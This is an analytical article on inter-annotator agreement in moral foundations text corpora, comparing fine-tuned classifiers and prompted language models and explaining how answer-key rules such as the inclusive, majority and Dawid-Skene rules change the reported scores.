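| Foundation | PABAK, Twitter | PABAK, Reddit | PABAK, news | Kappa, Twitter, virtue pole | Kappa, Twitter, vice pole |
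|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | .71 | .67 | .33 | .10 to .44 | .18 to .46 |
| Fairness | .63 | .64 | .36 | .03 to .53 | .16 to .49 |
| Loyalty | .62 | .82 | .38 | .11 to .64 | .06 to .36 |
| Authority | .52 | .78 | .41 | −.10 to .54 | .05 to .53 |
| Sanctity | .58 | .83 | .44 | .10 to .28 | .07 to .28 |

In the Reddit column, the foundations rank for agreement in exact order of rarity, so sanctity's first place doesn't by itself show that it is the easiest to agree on. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (Trager, Ziabari and colleagues, 2022) gives majority counts of 323 comments for sanctity, 598 for loyalty, 1,047 for authority, 2,032 for care, and about 2,300 for the two halves of fairness combined. It also reports kappas, most of which are low.

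Agreement on sanctity looks different when the measure corrects for chance. *Learning Moral Diversity*, a 2026 study of the Twitter corpus, uses Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but can handle annotators who labelled different sets of texts. The study reports low to moderate agreement on every foundation, with noticeably lower agreement on authority, loyalty and sanctity than on the other two.

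Agreement depends on the topic as well as the foundation. In the Twitter corpus, the kappa for the virtue pole of loyalty is .64 for Black Lives Matter and .11 for hate speech. *The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus* (2024), which covers Chinese social media posts, likewise found high kappas in about half of its topics and lower ones in the rest. According to the paper, this is because some topics are explicitly moral, while posts on the others are often ambiguous.

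Annotators also disagree about whether a text expresses any moral foundation at all. Skorski and Landowska give a PABAK of .34 for tweets and .38 for Reddit comments on this question, so two annotators gave the same answer only about 67% and 69% of the time.

The two teams' Twitter figures are not fully consistent. Hoover and colleagues' figures imply a PABAK of at least about .72 for sanctity as a whole, because two annotators who disagree about a merged foundation must also disagree about at least one of its poles. Skorski and Landowska report .58, probably because they used the version of the files with 23 annotators, as *Learning Moral Diversity* apparently did.

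The news figures, from .33 to .44, should not be compared with the others, because each news reader looked for only one assigned foundation per article. Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues (2022) point out in *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification* that three readers looking for care, authority and loyalty might all highlight the same sentence. The data would then show three different labels, even though no reader had rejected another's label. Other sentences have highlights from only one reader, which looks like perfect agreement. Nguyen and colleagues give no agreement rate for their news data, because they had cut the sentences out of longer articles.

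### Does more training produce more agreement?

The news team preferred a crowd to trained experts partly because of six studies in *Extracting Latent Moral Information from Text Narratives* (Weber, Mangus and colleagues, 2018). In the first four, students read political news articles and chose the most salient foundation in each from a list of six that included liberty, then did the same for people and organisations in the article.

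| Training | Students | Mean kappa, whole article | Mean kappa, people and organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year-long honours seminars, with about 2.5 hours of training a week | 19 | .20 | .21 |
| One hour online, then weekly one-hour meetings for two academic quarters | 3 | .15 | .14 |
| One hour online | 225 | .13 | .09 |

Researchers who analyse texts usually want a reliability of about .8, and none of these groups came close. In Weber and colleagues' study, one highly trained pair picked the same foundation for 53 of 126 articles. One of them chose sanctity for six articles and the other for one, which was not among those six.

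Weber and colleagues concluded that training makes no substantial difference to agreement. They suspect that many of the reliabilities reported in earlier studies, which ranged from .73 to 1.00, were inflated. Annotators in such studies often discuss hard cases with each other, and researchers may revise the instructions and retest until agreement is high enough. Weber and colleagues used an online platform to keep their annotators independent, and they think this is a major reason their own figures were so low.

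Despite these results, training may still be useful for the kind of labels in the Twitter and Reddit corpora. Weber and colleagues asked which foundation was most salient, and Hoover and colleagues had found that annotators agree much less about that than about which foundations are present. Whole news articles also give readers more to disagree about than tweets. The most trained group agreed most, and its kappa for people and organisations was more than twice that of the least trained group. But this comparison is imprecise because the 225 students with little training labelled only about eight articles each.

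In the last two studies, Weber and colleagues replaced this task with highlighting. A group of 227 students tried it first, followed by the online crowd whose highlights became the news corpus. Kappa does not suit free highlighting, so the researchers checked whether each highlight resembled other highlights for the same foundation more than highlights for the other four. Random highlighting would pass this check about 20% of the time. In the crowd study, the pass rate was between 22% and 25% for four of the foundations and 31% for sanctity, though the method inflated the sanctity figure. A comparison with simulated random highlighters showed that the crowd's results were very unlikely to be due to chance. The agreement was still only a little better than random, although Weber and colleagues call it acceptable, and it can't show that the crowd agreed more than trained students would have.

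Hoover and colleagues also distrust high agreement, but they think annotators need enough training to share a set of concepts and a few rules of thumb, and that the training should stop before it starts "fabricating agreement". An untrained reader may not know, for instance, that betraying one's role falls under authority in the theory. If two annotators disagree because one of them never learned this, their disagreement is not evidence about their morals.

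Trager and colleagues repeat the warning about inflated agreement, but they chose their five main annotators partly by how well each agreed with the others. Choosing annotators this way can raise agreement because it excludes people who see things differently.

### Disagreement as error

Some disagreements are mistakes, made when annotators get tired, misread sarcasm or click the wrong box. If most are mistakes, researchers should find the bad labels and remove them. Mokhberian and colleagues tried two ways of doing this, which they call noise audits.

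One way to handle disagreement is to remove texts whose labels are too mixed, as measured by entropy, −Σ P log P, where P is the share of a text's marks that went to each label. One example is a tweet about the police beating Freddie Gray, who was unarmed and died. It got two marks each for harm, cheating, betrayal and nonmoral, and one each for authority and subversion. These ten marks give an entropy of about 2.5 bits, compared with zero if they had all gone to one label.

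Entropy measures disagreement poorly here because annotators may choose several labels. If five people all marked a tweet as both harm and cheating, they would agree completely, but the tweet would have an entropy of 1 bit. A filter based on entropy therefore tends to remove texts that express more than one concern, including some that all annotators labeled the same way.

The other way is to remove individual labels that look out of place. A language model gives each text an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings are close together. For each label an annotator gave, a program then calculates the text's average distance from other texts with that label (a) and from texts with the nearest different label (b). The silhouette score is (b − a) / max(a, b). If a tweet marked as loyalty is mostly surrounded by tweets marked as authority, the loyalty label gets a low score and the program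 may delete it, while keeping other annotators' labels for the same tweet.

Mokhberian and colleagues trained classifiers on the filtered data. Removing labels with low silhouette scores improved performance on all three corpora. Removing texts with high entropy helped on Twitter, but only slightly on Reddit and not at all on news. Removing the same amount of data at random did not help.

These gains are weaker evidence of labeling errors than they seem. The researchers filtered each dataset before splitting it into training and test sets, so the filter also removed difficult cases from the test. The gains may come from better training or from an easier test, and the published comparison can't separate the two. The silhouette filter also deletes labels that differ from those of similar texts, which almost by design makes the remaining labels easier to predict from the wording. It could delete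 a good label from an annotator who noticed something unusual about a tweet.

Even the examples of labeling errors are open to argument. Mokhberian and colleagues show a tweet that reads "no justice, no peace" and say that the labels degradation and nonmoral are unrelated to it. In their coding guide, Trager and colleagues change the label of a CNN tweet quoting the same chant from nonmoral to proportionality. Someone could defend the original label by arguing that CNN was only reporting what a crowd had shouted.

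### Disagreement as real difference

Mokhberian and colleagues give another example, a tweet by someone delighted at the arrest of six officers over Gray's death. They think its labels depend on whether the annotator supports the police, so disagreement reflects moral outlook rather than error. They warn that filtering could remove the views of particular groups, and suggest balancing the deletions across groups or prioritizing labels from minorities.

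Hoover and colleagues write in their coding guide that nobody can determine the true accuracy of a label, "because there is no objective criterion to which it can be compared." The closest substitute is consensus within some group. When trained annotators disagree, the link between the text and the foundation may be weak, illusory, or present only under certain conditions. Training annotators until they agree would hide this problem but wouldn't change the link itself.

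Weber and colleagues also treat disagreement as information. They found that pairs of annotators agreed more when they were confident, when the text was easier and when their political views were similar. They rightly argue that disagreement can't be pure noise if these factors predict it, but their full statistical model explained only 5.6% of the variation in agreement. The rest could be noise or stable differences that they did not measure.

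A better test is whether a person's labels are consistent enough to predict. Trager and colleagues gave language models up to 30 examples of one annotator's labels and had them predict others by the same person. They compared this with prompts that gave definitions from the coding guide and at most one example. The better approach varied with the model and the scoring method, and they called the result inconclusive. The 30 examples might have helped more if each annotator had a strong and steady moral outlook, but 30 comments contain very few cases of a rare foundation such as sanctity.

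The same experiment shows how much a model's score can depend on whose labels it is scored against. With the definitions in its prompt, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b had an average F1 of 0.28 against one annotator's labels, 0.39 against another's, and 0.35 against the combined labels. The annotators did not all label the same comments, so differences between the comments may explain part of the gap.

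Both kinds of disagreement are surely present in these corpora, but the agreement figures can't show how much of each there is. It would help to have annotators label some of the texts again a few weeks later. Those who changed their answer were probably unsure or careless the first time or the second, and those who repeated it more likely have a settled view.

### What can a score mean without an objective answer?

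If consensus is the only standard, a machine that disagrees with the answer key has labeled the text differently from most of a small group of people, which is not necessarily a mistake about morality. For the sanctity label in the All Lives Matter tweets, trained annotators confirmed each other's marks about 22% of the time, so another competent annotator would also get a low score when measured against one of them.

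Some answers are still better than others, even without an objective criterion. Whether a joke is funny depends only on how people react to it, but a comedian can be wrong about whether an audience will laugh. Similarly, a model that found no concern with care in the post about the council letting children drink filthy water would be wrong about how nearly everyone reads it.

Researchers can also use the degree of consensus as the target. Suppose nine out of ten annotators saw care in the post about the council, and three out of ten saw sanctity. With a yes-or-no key, researchers have to mark sanctity as present or absent, and the choice depends on their rule for combining the labels. A graded key would record .9 for care and .3 for sanctity. A model that gave those two probabilities would score better than one that gave each label a probability of 0 or 1, because it would also have predicted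 where people disagree. Graded scoring fits Hoover and colleagues' view that a label becomes more certain as the group approaches consensus. Skorski and Landowska similarly use a statistical model of the annotators' disagreements instead of a fixed key.

The main practical difficulty is the small number of annotators per text. If 30% of people would see sanctity in a post, three annotators chosen at random would all leave it unmarked about 34% of the time, and at least two would mark it about 22% of the time. The same post could enter the key as a clear negative or a majority positive, depending on who read it. Over thousands of texts these chance differences partly cancel out, so a graded key can still show whether a model's confidence rises with the share of people who see a foundation, but it can do little to settle a single disputed tweet with three labels.

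## How well do machines reproduce the labels?

On tweets and Reddit comments, the best fine-tuned classifiers reach an average F1 of a little over 0.7 against the annotators' combined labels, while prompted models mostly reach between 0.4 and 0.6. A fine-tuned classifier is a language model, usually a small one, that researchers have trained further on labelled examples from a corpus. A prompted model gets only instructions and sometimes a few examples. Some researchers treat this gap as a sign that general-purpose models have limited moral abilities.

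### Classifiers and prompts up to 2024

Nguyen and colleagues trained a classifier called Mformer on all three corpora. It consists of five copies of a small model called RoBERTa, one for each foundation. MoralBERT (2024) uses the closely related BERT, a 2018 model that converts text into numbers for a classifier but doesn't write replies.

These classifiers rarely get every label on a text right. In *Exploring LLMs’ Ability to Spontaneously and Conditionally Modify Moral Expressions*, Greco, La Cava and colleagues (2025) counted the texts on which a classifier's labels exactly matched the human ones. Among texts with at least one moral label, MoralBERT matched exactly on about 15% of tweets and 14% of Reddit comments, even though its training data included both corpora. Exact matching is a harsh standard because a classifier that finds care but misses fairness gets no credit, whereas F1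 gives credit for each label separately.

The first tests of prompted GPT models gave even worse results. Rathje and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on several psychological datasets, including the Reddit corpus, and Abdurahman and colleagues (2024) compared language models with older methods on the same comments. Both teams' results suggested that prompted models performed worse than fine-tuned ones.

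The poor results were partly due to the prompt. Rathje and colleagues asked about one foundation at a time. *MoVa* repeated this with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, then asked the same model about all five foundations in a single prompt. The model's F1 on Reddit comments rose from 0.21 to 0.43 for authority and from 0.14 to 0.38 for sanctity.

To find out why, the team again asked about one foundation at a time, but added the model's earlier answers for the other four. Scores rose about as much as before, so the team suggested that the model was using links between the foundations. However, those earlier answers came from the all-at-once prompt, which also describes the text as "morality-related". The one-at-a-time prompt doesn't, so that hint may account for some of the gain. Either way, changing the question doubled the same model's score on the same comments.

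### GPT-4 against individual annotators

Bulla and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison between prompted models and people. The Reddit files they started from had 17,886 comments, and they tested the models on 5,594 of them. They dropped:

- all 7,169 comments on French politics, because the annotators agreed too little about them
- comments that only one annotator had labelled, or that annotators had labelled with uncertain confidence
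- comments that had received both a nonmoral label and a foundation label.

They also left out the thin morality label and merged equality and proportionality into fairness. Removing comments with mixed labels removes many of the hard cases, as Skórski and Landowska objected, so the scores are probably higher than they would be on the whole corpus. This affects the comparison between GPT-4 and the annotators less, because easier comments raise the scores of both.

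In the answer key, a foundation counted as present if at least half of the annotators had marked it. Bulla and colleagues tried a single prompt, in which they asked whether the comment was moral and which foundations it expressed, and a double prompt, in which they first asked whether the comment was moral and then asked about the foundations only if the model answered yes. GPT-4 labeled too many comments as moral under the single prompt, and its overall F1 rose from 0.50 to 0.55 under the double prompt.

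Their comparison with people used only the comments about everyday life, and they scored each annotator against a key made from the other annotators' labels. The table gives GPT-4's results with the double prompt.

| Foundation | GPT-4 precision, all comments | GPT-4 recall, all comments | GPT-4 F1, all comments | Annotators' F1, everyday comments | GPT-4 F1, everyday comments, same keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
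| Care | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Fairness | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Loyalty | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Authority | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Sanctity | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| All five | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.66 |

On every foundation except care, GPT-4's main error was applying the label too often. Fewer than one in five of its authority labels matched the answer key. But the human annotators also scored poorly on authority when compared with each other, so GPT-4's difficulty there is not specific to machines.

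The best single annotator had an overall F1 of 0.71, slightly above GPT-4's 0.69 on the same comments. The gap was much wider on authority, at 0.67 to 0.23, but every recall figure in that comparison is a multiple of one quarter, which suggests that the answer key labeled only four comments as authority.

People were also slightly better at detecting whether a comment had moral content, with an F1 of 0.84 to GPT-4's 0.81, although GPT-4 scored higher than four of the six individual annotators. So GPT-4 labelled these fairly easy comments about as well as a trained student.

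### Small models on the Reddit corpus

Trager and colleagues added baselines when they revised their paper on the Reddit corpus. They scored each model against the majority vote, using labels for equality, proportionality and thin morality as well as the older foundations. The table shows F1 for Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and for BERT, which is much smaller.

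| Label | Llama, instructions only | Llama, five examples | Llama, fine-tuned | BERT, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Equality | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Proportionality | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Loyalty | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Authority | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Sanctity | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| Thin morality | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.39 |

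Scores are mostly lower for rarer labels, though BERT did fairly well on sanctity, the rarest. BERT's scores also varied by topic. On care, it scored 0.72 for comments about everyday life but only 0.43 for those about French politics.

Trager and colleagues conclude that large language models "continue to lag behind" fine-tuned models like BERT. Their table supports this only for small prompted models, because both models they prompted, including Ministral, have eight billion parameters. Size matters a lot in this task. In Bulla and colleagues' test, Llama 2 with seven billion parameters scored an overall F1 of 0.30, Llama 3 with 70 billion scored 0.45, and the far larger GPT-4 scored 0.55.

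The two middle columns are more informative because they compare the same model under different conditions. Training Llama on the students' labels raised its F1 on equality from 0.29 to 0.51, while putting five examples in the prompt lowered it to 0.21.

### Newer classifiers and newer prompts

Fu and Rizoiu published a broader comparison in 2026. Their classifier, CHARM, is a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. It learned from 30% of the training texts in the three main corpora, plus a smaller set of tweets in which annotators had highlighted the words behind each label. Fu and Rizoiu compared it with Mformer, with the all-at-once prompt and with a plainly prompted model from Alibaba, Qwen-32B. They also used collections of text on which neither CHARM nor Mformer had trained, including the last four in this table of F1 scores:

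| Texts | CHARM | Mformer | All-at-once prompt | Qwen-32B, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter corpus | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Reddit corpus | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| News corpus | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Debate arguments | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Rules of thumb about everyday life | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Rules of thumb about chatbot replies | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
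| Psychologists' vignettes | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.79 |

On the three corpora, both classifiers beat both prompted systems by a wide margin. Elsewhere, their lead shrank or disappeared. In the largest reversal, Qwen-32B beat Mformer by 0.27 on the vignettes, short scenarios that psychologists wrote to illustrate violations of particular foundations.

No published test of the labels appears to include a model released in 2026. The newest models tested are Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, all from 2025. These are well behind the models now in use, so current models would probably score higher than the prompted models reported here.

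### What does the classifiers' lead mean?

The larger models miss or misname concerns that trained students marked, though they were trained on far more text about morality than BERT was. This doesn't show that they lack moral understanding. If a higher score meant more moral understanding, BERT would understand morality better than Llama-3-8B, and few people would believe that of a model that can't answer a question about right and wrong.

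A different explanation is that the score rewards learning one team's labelling habits. Five students labelled most of the Reddit corpus, so the training labels and the test labels came from the same people. In the post about the council that let children drink filthy water, for example, it is partly a matter of convention whether negligent officials count as authority and whether the word "filthy" is enough for sanctity. A classifier trained on thousands of these students' labels can learn what they usually decide in such cases and how often they mark each foundation, whereas a prompted model has to guess.

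The way F1 works supports this explanation. F1 depends on a model's cutoff between yes and no, whereas AUC depends only on how well the model ranks the texts. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive text above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. In Fu and Rizoiu's comparison, Mformer leads the all-at-once prompt on Reddit by 0.18 in F1 but by only 0.04 in AUC (0.84 to 0.80). On the news corpus, the leads are 0.16 and 0.04. The prompted model ranked these texts almost as well as Mformer, and probably lost much of its F1 because its cutoff differed from the annotators'. The comparison is only a rough guide, since a small difference in AUC can matter more when a label is rare, and Fu and Rizoiu took the AUC figures from an earlier paper. On Twitter, the AUC gap is 0.12, so the prompted model's ranking was clearly worse there too.

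Training on the labels can also make a model worse at labeling other kinds of text. *MoVa* fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on between 50 and 30,000 examples from Mformer's training set and tested it on four collections of other texts. Training on 50 or 300 examples often lowered its scores, especially for loyalty and sanctity. Even after training on 30,000 examples, the original prompted model was the best system in 12 of 20 comparisons. If the labels had mainly taught the model to understand the foundations better, it should have improved on most kinds of text. Similarly, in Skórski and Landowska's test on Reddit comments, training a classifier on tweets instead of Reddit comments cut its lead over Claude Sonnet 4 by roughly half or more on every foundation.

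CHARM must have learned more than its original annotators' habits, though, because it also predicted other people's labels. Fu and Rizoiu had three new annotators label 100 tweets about COVID-19 without seeing CHARM's answers, and CHARM reached an AUC of 0.84 against their majority vote. But nobody scored a prompted model on those tweets, so the result doesn't show whether CHARM would have kept its lead.

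The vignettes are not decisive either, because psychologists published them in 2015 and a large model's training data may include them or discussions of them.

### Giving the model the coding guide

Giving a prompted model the instructions that the students had could separate the two explanations. If the model mainly lacks the team's conventions, its score should rise towards the classifier's. If it still misses concerns that nearly every annotator marked, that would strengthen the case that it lacks understanding.

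Trager and colleagues came close to running this test with the definitions prompt from their study of individual annotators, which also summarizes the coding guide's procedure. In it, they tell the model to check for the specific foundations before settling on no label, not to guess at the writer's intentions, and not to rely on moral-sounding words. gpt-oss-20b had an average F1 of 0.35 against the combined labels with this prompt, and 0.25 when given 20 labelled examples instead. Qwen3-30B scored 0.25 with the definitions prompt and 0.30 with 30 examples. Trager and colleagues report that models trained to reason before answering did best with the definitions, while the others did better with examples.

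BERT's scores on the same six foundations average 0.49, so even gpt-oss-20b, given the guide, scored well below BERT. But the prompt was only a summary, while the students had two months of training with discussion and practice. The experiment also didn't test the models with bare instructions, so it can't show how much the guide itself added.

*MoVa* found no significant gain from adding definitions to the all-at-once prompt, but its definitions did not come from the corpora's coding guides. For example, it illustrated authority with the sentence "Respect for authority is something all children need to learn". A general-purpose model can probably recognize authority in that sentence with little help. A more useful definition would indicate whether the student annotators would mark authority in a complaint about a careless council.

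Researchers can also look inside the models for patterns of activity that correspond to each foundation. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) uses vignettes to find these patterns and human-labelled Reddit comments to check them, and concludes that the differences between foundations are unlikely to come from a single general sense of badness. If a model represents a distinction internally but its answers don't match the labels, the problem may lie in how it turns that information into a yes or no. However, a model doesn't necessarily use every pattern that researchers can detect in it.

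A better experiment would have a second team train on the same guide and relabel the test comments without seeing the first team's labels. Researchers would then score the old classifier and a current prompted model against both sets of labels, testing the prompted model once with bare instructions and once with the full guide. If the classifier's lead came from the first team's labeling habits, it should shrink on the second team's labels. If the lead stayed the same, the classifier would have learned something about the foundations themselves that the prompted model was missing.

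## Why did two tests of the same model on the same texts reach opposite verdicts?

In July 2025, Skórski and Landowska reported that Claude Sonnet 4 and other prompted models miss much of the moral content in tweets and Reddit comments. In August, the same researchers reported that these models miss far less of it than people do. Both studies used the Reddit corpus, so Claude Sonnet 4's false negative rates are easy to compare. In July, the researchers tried a simple prompt and one they had engineered to get better results.

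| Foundation | Missed in July, simple prompt | Missed in July, engineered prompt | Missed in August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctity | 69.5% | 60.5% | 7.9% |
| Loyalty | 53.5% | 44.6% | 8.7% |
| Care | 31.6% | 25.6% | 5.3% |

The two papers also drew opposite conclusions. The July paper reports "fundamental limitations in LLMs' moral reasoning capabilities" and warns about using such models in chatbots and content moderation. By August, Skorski and Landowska credited the models with "more sensitive moral detection capabilities" than people have.

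Most of the difference comes from how the pair built the answer key. In July they used the inclusive rule, which counts a foundation as present if even one annotator marked it. In August they used a statistical model that estimates how often each annotator is wrong, and they included the language model's own answers in its input.

### What else changed between July and August

The model's answers changed too, and a new key could not have caused that. The July figures imply that under the simple prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 marked loyalty in about 14% of the Reddit comments. In August it marked loyalty in 19.5% of the comments that, according to the key, lacked it and in over 90% of those that had it, so it must have marked at least 19.5% of all comments.

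The most likely reason is a difference in the prompts. In August, the prompts avoided instructions that might push a model towards marking more or less, and asking for step-by-step reasoning made no significant difference. But the wording still differed from that of the July prompts, and small changes of wording can matter a lot in this task.

With the engineered prompt from July, the model marked loyalty in about 22% of comments. It marked about the same share in August if the August key was about as strict as a majority vote, under which about 4% of comments count as loyalty. Yet it missed 44.6% of the positives with the July prompt and only 8.7% in August. On this estimate, more generous marking accounts for about 9 of the 45 percentage points between the simple prompt's miss rate and the August rate, and the key accounts for most of the rest. The estimate is rough, because two prompts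 can lead a model to mark the same number of comments but different ones.

Prompts can certainly move the false negative rate by a large amount. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 missed 58.4% of the loyalty comments with the simple prompt and only 25.6% with the engineered one. Its false positive rate rose from 9.1% to 34.8%, however, and its F1 fell. A low false negative rate is therefore easy to get from a model that marks freely. (Some of the July figures for the engineered prompt are doubtful. On Reddit, the results for Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's o4-mini are identical to the third decimal place, which is probably a copying error.)

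The two tests also compared the models with different baselines. The July test used DeBERTa, a small classifier fine-tuned on labels combined under the same inclusive rule as the test labels. The August test used individual annotators. A model can do worse than a specialised classifier and better than a typical student annotator, so the two rankings don't contradict each other. The false negative rates are harder to reconcile because they describe the same model on the same corpus.

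### How the rule changes the result

Three of the rules that researchers use only require counting:

- The inclusive rule needs one mark from any annotator.
- The majority rule needs marks from at least half of the annotators.
- The strict majority rule needs marks from more than half.

The two majority rules differ only when annotators tie. If two of four annotators see sanctity in a tweet, the majority rule counts sanctity as present and the strict rule counts it as absent. Three annotators can't tie on a yes-or-no question, so the choice makes no difference for the Hurricane Sandy tweets, where three students labelled each tweet. With two annotators, a single mark is already half, so the majority rule gives the same labels as the inclusive rule.

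An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Three people and a language model label the same 100 texts for one foundation.

| People who marked the text | Number of texts | Texts the model also marked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 3 |
| One | 20 | 4 |
| Two | 12 | 10 |
| Three | 8 | 8 |

The model marks 25 texts whichever rule the researchers choose. It tends to mark what several people marked and to skip what only one person did. Its scores against the two keys look like this, next to the average scores of the three people:

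| | Inclusive rule | Majority rule |
|---|---|---|
| Positives in the key | 40 | 20 |
| Positives the model finds | 22 (55%) | 18 (90%) |
| Positives the average person finds | 57% | 80% |
| Model's false positive rate | 5% | 9% |
| Average person's false positive rate | 0% | 8% |
| Model's balanced accuracy | 75% | 91% |
| Average person's balanced accuracy | 78% | 86% |

Under the inclusive rule, the model misses 45% of the positives and does slightly worse than the average person. Under the majority rule, it misses 10% and does better than the average person. The choice of rule could therefore lead to opposite verdicts, with the inclusive rule producing the July paper's and the majority rule the August paper's.

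The zero in the first column comes from the inclusive rule. Each annotator's marks go into the key, and one mark is enough to make a text positive, so no annotator can produce a false positive. The model can, because its marks do not go into the key. Any comparison between a model and the annotators whose labels form an inclusive key is therefore biased towards the annotators.

### Missing moral content by the July standard

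The same thing happens on a larger scale in the Reddit corpus. *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (Skórski, 2026) lists, for each of the corpus's three parts, how many comments at least one annotator marked for each foundation. Comparing the totals with the majority counts that Trager and colleagues published with the corpus shows how many of the positives in an inclusive key were marked by only a minority of annotators. The fourth column gives the result for an imaginary labeller who copies the majority vote without error.

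| Foundation | Comments with at least one mark | Comments with a majority of marks | Inclusive positives missed by copying the majority | Inclusive positives missed by Claude Sonnet 4, simple prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 26% | 13% | 52% | 31.6% |
| Fairness | 30% | 14% | 52% | 49.3% |
| Authority | 19% | 6% | 66% | 57.3% |
| Loyalty | 11% | 4% | 66% | 53.5% |
| Sanctity | 10% | 2% | 79% | 69.5% |

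The percentages are approximate because the two sources count slightly different numbers of comments. Still, a labeller who always agreed with the majority would have missed more positives than Claude Sonnet 4 did on every foundation. The model's false negative rate was highest on Sanctity, where the inclusive rule also adds the most positives relative to the majority rule, nearly four for every one that a majority supports.

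This undermines one of the arguments in the July paper. Skórski and Landowska found that models give each text fewer labels than the key does, even when the prompt encourages them to give several, and took this as a sign of a conservative bias. But an inclusive key combines the marks of everyone who read a text, so a single reader will nearly always mark less than the key does. In the invented case above, each person marks about 23 texts on average, while the key has 40 positives.

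"Under-detection of moral content" is also a misleading name for what the pair found. When they scored the models on whether a comment expressed any foundation, Claude Sonnet 4 missed 17.8% of the positives with the simple prompt and 6.7% with the engineered one. Its false positive rates were higher, at 37% and 63% respectively. Some of those false positives may well have been moral comments, since the pair, like Nguyen and colleagues, counted thin morality as no foundation. The model flagged most of the moral comments but often assigned them different foundations than the annotators did.

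The July result still suggests that most marks made by only one student were not slips, because no program could predict slips from the text. About 80% of the sanctity positives in the inclusive key lack a majority. If those marks had been scattered at random, even a classifier that ranked every majority positive at the top would have reached an AUC of only about 0.60. The DeBERTa classifier reached 0.86, and a version trained on tweets that students had labelled for an earlier project reached 0.80 on the Reddit comments.

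When only one student sees sanctity in a text, something in the text has usually prompted it. It could be a faint but real moral concern, or just a word such as "filthy" that only some people react to. The classifier learned to pick up these cases because its training labels rewarded it for doing so. The prompted models were asked which foundations a text expressed, but they weren't told that the answer key included every foundation that even one student had marked.

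### How the August key works

For the August study, the pair used a Dawid-Skene model, named after the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene. It treats every label as the report of a fallible witness. Each text either expresses the foundation or doesn't, nobody can observe which, and the labels are evidence about it. The model has two ingredients:

- π is the share of all texts that express the foundation.
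- θ_j(c, y) is the probability that labeller j gives the answer y when the true state is c.

For a yes-or-no question, the second ingredient comes down to two numbers per labeller, the false negative rate and the false positive rate. The probability of all the labels together is then

P(labels) = Π_i Σ_c π_c Π_j θ_j(c, y_ij)

where i runs over the texts, c over the two possible states (present and absent, with π_present = π and π_absent = 1 − π), and j over the people who labelled text i. A computer searches for the values that make the observed labels most probable. The Bayesian part of the method is a set of prior assumptions about those values, which keeps them from going to extremes when there is little data.

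Once the computer has the error rates, it can work out how likely it is that a particular text expresses the foundation:

P(present | labels) = π Π_j θ_j(present, y_j) / [π Π_j θ_j(present, y_j) + (1 − π) Π_j θ_j(absent, y_j)]

*Does AI have a “better conscience” than we do?*, an article about the study published by Landowska's own university, Kozminski, calls this probability a "soft label". It improves on counting votes because a mark from a careful student counts for more than one from a student who marks everything, and a text that divides the annotators can get a probability of 50% instead of a forced yes or no.

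The method estimates how careful each annotator is from how often they agree with the others. If other people rarely share an annotator's sanctity marks, the method assigns that annotator a high false positive rate and gives those marks less weight. This works well when many people label the same texts and make their mistakes independently.

The labellers' errors are probably not independent here. Suppose a student marks sanctity in the post about the council's filthy water only because of the word "filthy", and a language model does the same. The formula counts their answers as two separate pieces of evidence, although one misleading word produced both. The method also assumes that a labeller's error rates are the same for every text, but agreement in these corpora varies widely by topic. Finally, it treats the annotators' differences as errors about a hidden fact, an assumption Hoover and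 colleagues doubted when they wrote that labels have no objective criterion.

### How far the model writes its own key

The August study treats the language model as one more annotator in this process, so the model's labels help determine which texts count as positive. The same calculation produces the model's score, which is the average of its estimated rates of marking positive texts and leaving negative texts unmarked.

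How much this helps depends on how many people labelled each text. The news data have only about 1.3 human labels per passage, so the language model often supplies half of the labels. The calculation below shows the effect on a single passage, using the formula and the error rates that the study gives for authority. The average person missed 56.5% of the texts that express authority and wrongly marked 16.0% of those that don't, while the language model DeepSeek-V3 missed 18.2% and wrongly marked 19.0%. The calculation also assumes that 20% of texts express authority. Each row gives the probability that a text does so, given the labels in that row.

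| Human labels | People only | Model says yes | Model says no |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, who says no | 14% | 42% | 4% |
| One person, who says yes | 40% | 75% | 13% |
| Three people, no marks | 7% | 25% | 2% |
| Three people, one mark | 24% | 57% | 6% |
| Three people, two marks | 55% | 84% | 22% |
| Three people, three marks | 83% | 96% | 53% |

A passage that one person leaves unmarked has a 14% chance of expressing authority, based on that answer alone, so a model that marks it has probably made a mistake. The chance rises to 42% when the calculation includes the model's answer. The model's apparent false alarm then counts as almost half a success, and the person's answer counts as almost half a miss.

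The last four rows show that the problem remains with three annotators. When all the labels come from people, the method behaves much like a majority vote. One mark out of three leaves the foundation unlikely, and two make it slightly more likely than not. This is probably why the August false negative rates look like those from a majority rule. But when the people are split and the language model's label is added, that label decides which result is more likely. A foundation marked by one person becomes a probable positive if the model marks it too, and one marked by two people becomes a probable negative if the model doesn't.

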